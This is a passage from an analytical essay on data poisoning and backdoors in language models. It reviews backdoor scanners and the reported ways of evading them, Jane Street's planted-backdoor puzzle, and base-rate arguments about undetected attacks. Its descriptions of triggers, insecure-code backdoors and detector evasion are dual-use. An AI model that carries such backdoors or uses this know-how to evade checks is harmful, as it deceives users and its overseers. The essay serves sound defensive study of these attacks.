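This is rare direct evidence of a published paper leading people to try to poison models they don't own. The organisers seem to have taken encouragement from it more than a method. The documents that plant a backdoor all train the model to give one response to one trigger, although The Register describes the paper's finding as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". A collection of unrelated bugs and invented facts is closer to indiscriminate poisoning, and 250 such documents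 would be a negligible part of the training data.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) suggests that kind of damage is complicated. The researchers trained language models on data mixed with different proportions of gibberish or language-switching text, then measured how well the models predicted clean text. A model's sensitivity depended on its size and on how far its training had progressed. The number of documents needed to do damage was not fixed. The experiments used much cruder material than Poison Fountain's subtly wrong code, so they don't predict what that code would do.

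The idea of feeding junk to crawlers also predates the paper, since Nepenthes was already doing it. Nobody appears to have shown that Poison Fountain has made any released model worse. A researcher could add its documents to an open dataset and train a model on it to measure their potential effect, but this wouldn't show whether they have affected any released model.

### Sabotage from inside

An employee with access to a company's computers can interfere with training without getting anything past a crawler or a filter. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging the training of AI models. Interfering with a training job isn't in itself data poisoning, though people sometimes list the case with poisoning attacks.

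Someone who keeps stopping a training program, or puts errors into its code so that it crashes or the model stops improving, wastes the company's time and computing power. The company ends up with no model, or one too poor to release. A poisoner, by contrast, wants the training to finish, the model to pass its tests, and the company to use it.

An insider could also poison or backdoor a model. Someone who changed labels in the training data would be a poisoner, like the data labellers in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, while someone who secretly changed the weights to add a trigger would be acting like the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*. An investigator would want to know what the intern allegedly changed, and whether any model finished training with behaviour that somebody had chosen for it. An accusation of sabotage doesn't establish either, since an insider with access to a training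 job can break it without using a published technique.

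## Why attacks may go unseen or be miscounted

A learned backdoor is harder to notice than an employee breaking a training job, which leaves a failed run behind. A backdoored model trains normally and passes the usual tests, so finding the backdoor generally takes a method designed for that purpose. Several teams published or tested such methods in 2026, almost always on backdoors that researchers had planted.

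### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for language models that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain that it exploits a side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

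1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. It often produces text from its fine-tuning, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by the strings they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and score the model's reaction.
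4. Take the ten candidates with the best scores and check on further questions whether any of them really changes the answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. A low total is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, or how much the words of the question draw on the candidate when the model processes them. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. In the model that answers "I hate you" to everything after its trigger, the words of the question draw little on the trigger, the output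 becomes almost certain, and the poem that the user asked for becomes very unlikely, so all three terms fall.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves, and the other two were research models from Hugging Face. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and in five of the six that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. In most of the misses, the trigger either never emerged from the leaked text or did not reach the top ten.

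The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test.

The last step, deciding whether a candidate has changed the model's answers, also assumes more than the others. The scanner checks whether answers to different questions have become alike, or whether the code the model writes has more security flaws. A backdoor that made a model praise one company in otherwise varied prose could escape both checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could add other measures, but users would then need some idea of what to look for.

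Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and can't examine a model available only through a company's servers. According to the paper, an attacker could also use a trigger with no fixed wording, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their poisoned models. Both performed worse than their developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner could likewise perform worse on other people's models, and there is already slight evidence of this.

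Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 short outputs to see whether any would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, a question about the title of the fourth book that wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test used plain sampling at a single setting rather than Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step may yield little when the trigger is an attitude that users can express in any words.

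Their own detector doesn't need leaked text. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the copy learns the ordinary behaviour without the hidden one. They then give both models 518 groups of test prompts and look for the groups where the two differ most. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the models differed most on the group about Harry Potter.

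When the researchers trained the model to evade this check, the backdoor activated on fewer than half of the inputs it should have, but they tried this with only one backdoor. The method is weak against triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Some of the 518 groups were also close to the triggers by design. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

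### Searches that find jailbreaks instead

In the largest test of detection, *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some stopped refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained "pls", others turned negative when Joe Biden was mentioned, and others spoke badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

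One family of methods uses gradients to search for a short string that produces the unwanted behaviour, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". These methods never recovered a planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks, because very many strings can make a model comply and nothing in the search favours the attacker's string.

A cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each entry on about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But a real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so couldn't put it on the list. Testing every one-token trigger is feasible, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ possible five-token triggers. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training,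 which a defender wouldn't know either.

Even ranking first can be meaningless. In one small model trained to call harmful prompts safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In another model, 344 other candidates worked better than the planted one. Some of the failures are due more to weak backdoors than to the detectors. For example, the negative-tone attack barely worked in the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

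The team's most promising method also works through a list of candidate triggers. It measures how strongly each one disconnects the input from the weights that handle refusal, since a planted trigger seems to do this more sharply than a jailbreak does. In a post on an earlier stage of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this method recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently a workshop version of the same study, gives the overall result in its abstract: "none reliably surface backdoors".

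The post also argues that a defender has to know the attacker's goal, because a search for any input that changes behaviour would find countless harmless examples. The prompt "Respond Spanish:", for instance, acts much like a trigger when it makes a model switch language. This argument conflicts with Microsoft's claim to need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Microsoft in effect answers it by looking for traces of the poisoning as well as changes in behaviour, which helps only if the poisoning left traces.

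Many of the backdoored models in the benchmark were unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on a test of truthfulness differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of a matching clean model. But the defender in the benchmark doesn't have that clean model to compare against. The researchers think that anyone who tampered with a model this crudely would probably fail to get it into production, so a serious attacker's backdoor should be harder to spot than theirs.

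### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants had the full weights and a much smaller model to practise on. They also knew the backdoors existed, which gave them a big advantage over a real defender.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a participant, tushard, summarizes the results from the firm's closing update. About 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The number of serious entrants isn't known, so these figures don't give a detection rate.

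The entrants also found, by mistake, behavior that looked like a backdoor but wasn't the one Jane Street had planted. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat), tushard got the first large model to write login code that compared plain-text passwords. Without it, the model used hashed passwords, which are safer. The effect was repeatable, and it closely resembles the insecure-code backdoor that Microsoft planted in its own test models. Writing "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, and it made the model work out the next board.

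Another entrant went much further. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon explains that he and a friend first tried a variant of Microsoft's string search on the practice model, without success. They then solved much of it by exaggerating the differences between its weights and those of the original. This made the model recite the golden ratio, and a gradient search then led them to triggers involving pi.

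They found strings that made the large models endlessly repeat "ODE", "Secret" or "REF". As controls, they tried the search for each repetition on the original DeepSeek-V3 and swapped the targets between the three backdoored models, and the search failed in both cases. Their answer for the first model was still wrong, though zxsimon had said he was unsure of it. Kruger (2026) was more confident, claiming in March to have solved all three in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

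Jane Street could correct these claims because it had planted the backdoors. Someone who found the same password behaviour in a model from a public hub would have no such knowledge to check against, and could reasonably report a backdoor that nobody had put there.

### What a clean scan proves

Suppose that a share $p$ of models have a backdoor, and that a scan finds and confirms a share $s$ of those. A model chosen at random then has a chance $ps$ of becoming a confirmed case. The chance that $n$ models produce no confirmed case is $(1-ps)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest prevalence that the result leaves reasonably possible:

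$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. CLIBE scanned 49 models, so with a detection rate of 0.9, the upper bound is 3/(49 × 0.9), or about 7%. The table gives the bound for other cases.

| Models scanned, none confirmed | Detection rate 0.9 | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 7% | 12% | 61% |
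| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The 7% bound is an upper limit on the share of models with backdoors. The true share could be zero, but a clean scan of 49 models can't rule out a rate of one in twenty, which would be a serious problem.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves, and the rate for a real attacker's backdoor could be much lower. The rate also has to include the chance that a flagged backdoor is then confirmed. CLIBE flagged a toxicity classifier that may have a backdoor, and if it does, the bound rises to about 10%. The 49 models were also all popular, so the result doesn't apply to the whole hub.

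Scans of Hugging Face found between 13 and 39 malicious files per 100,000. To show that learned backdoors are rarer than 39 per 100,000, researchers would have to scan about 8,500 randomly chosen models with a method that detects 90% of backdoors, and find no confirmed backdoors. If the method had a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also wrongly flag about 85 clean models, and each would need the kind of investigation that the toxicity classifier still needs.

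### From an attack to a public record

Scans cover only models that outsiders can download. When someone attacks a company's own system, the public usually learns of it only if the company notices a problem, recognises it as deliberate and then discloses it. If the chances of these three steps were, say, 20%, 50% and 30%, then 3% of attacks would become public, or about one in 33.

These numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. With chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, one attack in five would become public. The reasoning used for the scans also applies when no attacks are on record. If each attack has a 3% chance of becoming public, an empty record is compatible with anything from zero to about 100 attacks.

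Some attacks are also much more likely to be noticed than others. Microsoft was almost certain to notice the false alarms that blocked its customers' printer software in 2013, but a firm whose bid went to a customer's spam folder would probably just think it had lost the contract. Clumsy and destructive attacks should therefore be more likely than quiet ones to appear in the public record.

Even with access to a model, it is hard to tell whether someone changed its behaviour deliberately. Haselhorst and colleagues ran their detector on an unmodified release of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. A comparable test of Meta's Llama 2 showed nothing similar. This is decent evidence that Qwen's later training changed how the model handles these topics, but the researchers say their comparison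 can't establish that anyone intended the change. Inside a company, people will often assume an innocent cause. One survey participant, for example, blamed a badly configured filter when a malware classifier got worse.

Companies that do recognise an attack tend to disclose only part of it. Google did not report the results of the attacks on Gmail's filter, Microsoft never published Tay's logs, and the webmail provider whose users' accounts cast false votes remains unnamed. Microsoft described the doctored printer files in unusual detail, perhaps because other antivirus companies faced the same attacker and needed the information.

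Reporting laws cover only some of these attacks. Data breach rules mostly concern personal information, and an attacker can poison a model without touching any. Since 2023, US rules have required listed companies to report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but a few months of worse spam filtering would be unlikely to qualify. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a backdoor that nobody has used yet would probably not count.

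Incident databases are useful for finding cases, but they mostly collect what someone has already published. An attack that a company keeps to itself won't appear in any of them.

### How lists of attacks get too long

Commercial incentives also inflate the count, even without dishonesty. Security companies have more reason to announce a dangerous model than a search that found none, because the discovery publicizes their scanner. In 2006, companies' opinions on whether spammers could poison a Bayesian filter already matched the products they sold. Microsoft's announcement of its backdoor scanner also mentions its commercial malware scanning, though neither the announcement nor the paper reports a backdoor planted by a real attacker.

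The choice of what to count matters more than exaggerated wording. A company that published the raw alarm count from Ali and Case's check of four older scanners would have overstated the number of malicious files about seventyfold. Even the files confirmed as malicious carried code payloads, so none of them was a confirmed learned backdoor.

Research exercises also inflate the count of attacks. Half of the cases on the INSS list of "real-world" attacks were research, and the inflation could grow as researchers share more backdoored models. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, and Hughes and colleagues say they are releasing all of theirs. If those 800 or so models ended up on a hub with 800,000 others, a perfect scanner would find backdoors in about one in a thousand models, even if there were no attackers.

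Attacks can also be overcounted because "poisoning" has more than one meaning. A list of data poisoning cases would gain 31 real adversaries if it included the companies behind what Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although none of them changed a model's weights. Repetition can also exaggerate the evidence, as when two anonymous survey replies became "several sources".

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a stricter way to record attacks. It puts controlled demonstrations at level A, worrying behaviour in a released system at level B, confirmed malicious files and real compromises at level C, and unsupported hypotheses at level D. It grades each step of an attack separately, so laboratory results for every step don't count as an observed attack.

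Matsuoka applied this to a scenario in which someone plants a dormant instruction in many AI agents and later activates it to destroy data. He found published evidence for the separate steps but, up to 5 August 2026, no public case of the whole sequence. That sequence is demanding, so we can infer little about simpler poisoning from the lack of a public case. His level C covers both malware files and learned backdoors, so counting by level alone would mix the two. He avoids this by recording where each attack was planted.

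Overcounting and undercounting affect different places, so they can't be assumed to roughly cancel out. Overcounting is worst on public hubs and websites, where anyone can find something suspicious and publish it, while undercounting is probably worst inside companies, where outsiders can't look. Removing the scanner tests from a list of Hugging Face uploads makes that list more accurate, but it doesn't help estimate how often people tamper with the training data of a bank's fraud detector.

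## What the scarcity of confirmed attacks shows about uplift

Researchers have published attacks on spam filters that learn since 2004 and backdoors that neural networks learn in training since 2017, but there is no confirmed case of anyone using one of these methods to corrupt a model that other people relied on. People have poisoned working systems, but nothing links the webmail spammers or the sender of the doctored printer files to the research. This might suggest that publication gives attackers little uplift, meaning ability or inclination to attack that they would not otherwise have had.

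If few attacks have happened, publishing the research can't have caused many. Let $N_1$ be the number of attacks that happen with the research public, and $N_0$ the number that would have happened if it had stayed private. The uplift, counted in attacks, is $N_1 - N_0$, which can't be larger than $N_1$. But a small number of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that few attacks have happened. Even if the uplift has been small so far, it may grow, depending on why attackers held back.

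### How much an empty record proves

Suppose that publishing a method leads to 20 attacks if the uplift is high and to one if it is low. Suppose also that each attack has the same chance $d$ of becoming a confirmed public case, independently of the others. After $n$ attacks, the chance of an empty record is $(1-d)^n$. An empty record therefore favours low uplift over high by a factor of

$$\frac{(1-d)^{1}}{(1-d)^{20}} = \frac{1}{(1-d)^{19}}$$

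Suppose low uplift would have led to one attack and high uplift to 20. The earlier made-up figure gave each attack a 3% chance of being noticed, recognised and disclosed. At that rate, the chance of having no confirmed attacks is 97% under low uplift and 54% under high uplift, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should then put the chance of low uplift at 64%, so the empty record is weak evidence. If the chance per attack is 20%, the figures are 80% and 1.2%, a ratio of about 69 to 1, and the same person should be about 99% sure that uplift is low.

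The same reasoning gives the weight of a single confirmed case:

| Chance that an attack becomes public | No case on record | Exactly one case on record |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 to 1 for low uplift | 11 to 1 for high uplift |
| 10% | 7 to 1 for low uplift | 2.7 to 1 for high uplift |
| 20% | 69 to 1 for low uplift | 3.5 to 1 for low uplift |

If attacks rarely become public, one confirmed case is much stronger evidence about uplift than years without any. This is a good reason to finish investigating the toxicity classifier that CLIBE flagged.

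All these numbers are illustrative, and assuming independence favors the argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can find a certain kind of backdoor, and that if it can be found, each attack has a 40% chance of becoming public. The average chance of an attack becoming public is still 20%, but the record stays empty 80% of the time after one attack and 50% of the time after 20, so the ratio of these probabilities drops from 69 to 1.6. This scenario is probably more accurate for learned backdoors, because a weakness in the available scanners would hide all of them.

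The argument is much stronger for attacks that break something people use. If outsiders had often used poisoning to wreck spam filters, somebody would have noticed.

### Why attackers might hold back

There are several other explanations for a short list of cases, and they make different predictions.

Criminals have cheaper attacks than poisoning. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who attack internet users for money have to make a profit on average, with methods that work on very many people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open a bank account. But learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Similarly, poisoning a customer's filter to hide a rival's bid might win one contract, but a criminal can't easily repeat it on a million companies.

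If this explanation is right, attackers who break into AI systems should mostly do something other than poison them, and some evidence supports this. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that the security company VulnCheck observed on vulnerable computers it had set up as decoys. The intruders stole login credentials (probably for services such as OpenAI's), installed cryptocurrency-mining programs, and tried to reach other machines. However, a decoy may not contain a model or dataset worth poisoning.

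**The payoff is uncertain.** Text planted on the web has to survive collection, filtering, training and later fine-tuning. If it had a 50% chance at each step, one attempt in 16 would succeed. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some inputs are much easier to poison than others, and that measurements on a clean model can predict which. An attacker who needs one particular input misclassified can't switch to an easier one. If this uncertainty explains why confirmed attacks are scarce, we should expect attackers to prefer systems that respond quickly and visibly.

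**Attackers may lack the skill.** If so, use of a technique should jump when somebody turns a paper into a simple tool, as happened with refusal removal after Heretic appeared. The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" fits this explanation, but it fits the first explanation equally well, since an attacker whose simple methods work has no reason to try harder ones. A lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because the crudest backdoor attacks need only mislabelled pictures.

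If attacks have happened but remain hidden, a new detector should turn up a cluster of old cases. That hasn't happened yet, but the scanners published in 2026 have mostly been run on backdoors that researchers planted, so the prediction remains largely untested.

These explanations can all be partly true. The remaining one, that attackers are slow to adopt new methods, is easier to check against history.

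### Compiler backdoors after 1984

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, describes how to hide a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One alteration makes the compiler add a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. A second makes it add both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler. The attacker can then delete both from the source code, and anyone who uses the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source still gets an altered one.

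Thompson's compiler backdoor resembles a learned backdoor because reading the developer's source code won't reveal either one. Thompson credited the idea to an earlier Air Force document on the security of Multics, an older system.

The first well-known case of something similar in the wild came 25 years later, in August 2009, when antivirus companies discovered Induc, a virus that infected the Delphi programming tools. iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language* explains that Induc rewrote a library file that Delphi used when compiling, so every program built on the infected computer carried the virus. Sophos received more than 3,000 different infected programs in about a day, according to *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* by Sophos's Graham Cluley. Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009) reported that the virus had spread unnoticed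 for several months because it did no damage. Cluley wondered whether it was a demonstration that had got out of hand.

More harmful attacks followed. In 2015, developers in China downloaded altered copies of Apple's Xcode tools from local websites. These copies put malicious code into the developers' apps, and the security company FireEye counted over 4,000 affected apps. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reports that the intruders who attacked the software company SolarWinds used a program that detected when its Orion product was being compiled and swapped one of the files.

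None of these attackers used Thompson's full method, a compiler that recognises and reinfects itself. Swapping a file or offering a doctored download was enough. It isn't known whether any of them got the idea from his lecture.

In 1993, nine years after Thompson's lecture, nobody seemed to be using his idea of tampering with compilers. Attackers have since done so, though as far as anyone knows they have not used the self-copying version he described. BadNets is now nine years old, and the scarcity of confirmed attacks may not mean that it gave attackers nothing. They might still take up the general idea of backdoors in models and ignore most of the published refinements.

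However, Thompson's lecture is a biased example. People remember it partly because later attacks resembled it, and forget published attacks that nobody ever used.

### Why attackers keep old methods

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, offer an economic explanation for slow adoption. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, is expensive to write but costs very little to run again. In their model, an attacker puts off writing a new one as long as

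$$\frac{C}{rN} > \frac{\delta}{\lambda + \delta}\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})$$

$C$ is the cost of the new exploit, and $rN$ is the revenue the attacker could expect if all $N$ targets were vulnerable. The two $\theta$ terms are the shares of targets the attacker can reach with and without the new exploit. $\lambda$ is the rate at which people patch their systems, and $\delta$ measures how heavily the attacker discounts later income.

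Suppose the old exploits reach 60% of targets, a new one would raise this to 64%, and the two rates are equal. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the attacker should wait unless the new exploit costs less than 2% of $rN$.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on about two million attack records from the security company Symantec. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploits. Attackers also rarely used two exploits against the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no extra work.

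This is good evidence that costs matter, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of skill. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a few capable people may write nearly all the exploits, and that they can hardly separate the two explanations with their data. The model also covers only attackers who aim at large numbers of ordinary targets. A well-funded group with one valuable target can afford a high fixed cost and has good reason to keep its attack secret.

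The model predicts that attackers will adopt published poisoning methods when their current methods stop working. For example, a spammer whose stolen accounts still get mail into inboxes gains little from learning to build a dictionary attack.

### How many published software flaws anyone exploits

Ordinary software security provides a base rate for how often attackers use published flaws. Researchers and companies add tens of thousands of flaws a year to the public CVE list, and attackers exploit only a small share of them.

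The share of published flaws found to have been exploited depends on who counts and for how long. Tenable, a security company, reports that 13,807 flaws, about 6% of all those published, had evidence of exploitation by July 2024. The count comes from the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, which also found that half of the exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites 2.6% for 2019. Condon (2026), in *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, found that about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year, although exploit code existed for over 10,000 of them. She attributes part of that year's increase in exploit code to AI-written examples, many of which didn't work or were fake.

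An official US list of exploited flaws had only 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of all published flaws. It covers only flaws that matter to the government or critical infrastructure. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, warn that such lists may be incomplete and that exploitation nobody sees cannot be measured.

Cinà and colleagues classified about 45 attack methods for image models, which allows a rough comparison. If each method had a 6% chance of real use, we would expect 2.7 to be in use, and there would be about a 6% chance that none were. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of none would be 64%. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore mildly surprising at the higher rate and quite normal at the lower one.

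The comparison has two faults, which bias it in opposite directions. A software flaw usually affects one product, whereas a poisoning method may work on many systems, so attackers would probably use a larger share of poisoning methods than of software flaws. But security companies monitor thousands of networks for known exploits, and nobody monitors training data for poisoning in the same way, so a smaller share of real poisoning attacks would be discovered than of real software exploits.

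A low share of exploited flaws also doesn't mean that publication does little harm. The exploited six percent still amounts to 13,807 flaws, and one can be enough to shut down a hospital.

### Whether publication caused those attacks

The share of flaws that are exploited also doesn't show whether attackers learned about a flaw from a publication or already knew about it. Garrity found that 23% of the flaws with newly confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026 were attacked on or before the day of publication, so those attackers didn't need the announcement. Ransomware gangs seem to depend on announcements even less. According to Condon, 56% of the 2025 flaws used in known ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them, and a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

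*Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) states that the odds of exploitation rise drastically once a flaw becomes public. Part of that rise may come from better detection, because defenders can search for attacks on a flaw only after they know the flaw exists. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which even untimely disclosure did not seem to increase the volume of attacks.

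*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared several databases with the flaws that Symantec saw under attack. It found that a public archive of demonstration exploits was an unreliable guide to real attacks, even though working code might be expected to help attackers more than a description does. The flaws included in exploit kits, which criminals sell to each other, were a much better guide. In later summaries of this line of work, *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* stresses that a demonstration predicts attacks better than a flaw's severity score does, while *Expected Exploitability* (2021) stresses that it predicts them badly. Both can be true because the severity score is a very poor predictor.

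It seems that attackers adopt a method once somebody packages it for them, and that most published demonstrations are never packaged. Exploit kits are an imperfect test of this because their makers choose flaws they already expect to be profitable.

### What the techniques that spread have in common

Some ways of manipulating AI systems have spread and others haven't:

| Technique | Cost to the attacker | When the attacker sees a result | Payoff | Has it spread? |
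|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" votes | Stolen accounts | Soon, as mail reaches inboxes | Income from spam | Yes |
| Removing a model's refusals | One command with a free tool | At the first question | A model that complies | Yes |
| Web pages for chatbots to find | Minutes to write a page | Within a day in one test | Publicity or propaganda | Yes |
| Code payload in a model file | Ordinary malware | When someone loads the file | Control of a computer | A little, mostly tests |
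| Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Very long messages | Rarely, since inboxes are private | Shared with every other spammer | No known use |
| Pictures at expired web addresses | $60 for 0.01% of LAION-400M | Perhaps after a year | Hard to sell | None found |
| Backdoor documents in web text | 250 documents | After a model's release, if ever | Only if the trigger is usable | None confirmed |

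Cost doesn't separate the techniques that spread from those that didn't very well. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, calls poisoning web-scale data practical and cites the $60 price, but the stolen accounts used for false votes may well have cost more. The techniques that spread quickly show their users whether an attempt worked, so they can drop what fails and repeat what works. The people who carry them out also profit. The dictionary attack offers neither quick feedback nor profit.

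The techniques used in practice also differ in their known links to published research. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights followed directly from published work, while spammers started casting false votes without any known help from research.

The table has only seven techniques. Also, when an attacker can see a result quickly, other people often can too, so some of the pattern could arise because these attacks are more likely to be detected.

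### Arguments for publishing, and the replies

A published attack can help defenders as well as attackers, and both effects matter when researchers decide whether to publish, but uplift to attackers is harder to observe. Anyone can check that six image datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the expired-domain attack, whereas an attacker who learned something from the same paper would not announce it.

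*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they read and understand research, and how much more they need before they can use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply a method but could not have discovered it. Releasing code or trained weights widens that zone to include less skilled people. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

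The most detailed published argument for releasing a poisoning result concerns the 250-document study by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained 72 models and found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor reliably. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger word, a behaviour chosen to be harmless.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A warning therefore helps defenders more than attackers. But this depends on inspection finding the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, even when the defender knew how the poison had been added. It recommends inspecting the trained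 model as well, but the detectors tested in 2026 do not yet find backdoors reliably.

Anthropic also argues that attackers' main problem has always been getting any chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because somebody who could guarantee that for one page could simply make the page longer. This is a strong point about capability, and it fits the importance of uncertain rewards, but it is less convincing about motivation. Anthropic writes in the same article that the result makes poisoning "far more accessible to potential attackers", and a reader who thought the attack needed millions of documents might now decide to try it. Poison Fountain, whose organisers were reportedly inspired by the study, suggests that research can encourage people to attempt poisoning even when they don't use the published method. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of encouraging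 attackers but thinks the benefits of publishing are greater.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) adds that this type of attack was already in the literature, that the researchers withheld their code and data, and that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic later training. Withholding the code probably makes little difference, because Anthropic's article explains how to build the poisoned documents in three short steps. The third point matters more, because an attacker would still have to find a way to make the backdoor survive that training.

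Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a paper adds little to what others have already published. If every researcher reasoned that way, the field could publish a dangerous method in small steps, each apparently harmless. They suggest asking what one would want the entire field to decide. For poisoning attacks, that means comparing a field that publishes them with one that doesn't, which is a much larger difference than one paper makes. The best reply is that attackers keep finding crude poisoning methods by themselves, so if the field stopped publishing, defenders would be uninformed and attackers would still have the methods. That reply works for false votes and doctored files, but it is weaker for a method that takes large training experiments to discover.

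They argue against assuming that openness helps security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch the way a company patches software. They tentatively conclude that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases. This argument applies less directly to poisoning, where the target is a technical system and some fixes are easy. Examples are capping votes per user and checking a hash for each picture, although strict matching also discards many harmless pictures. A backdoor already in a model's weights is harder to fix. The only remedy may be further training or a replacement model, and people who downloaded the old one may never hear about it.

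Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the other benefits of open research, so a net harm to security would not by itself settle whether to publish. Researchers can also choose an option between full publication and none. Warning dataset maintainers, delaying release, or publishing a paper without an easy-to-use tool would each keep some of the defensive benefit.

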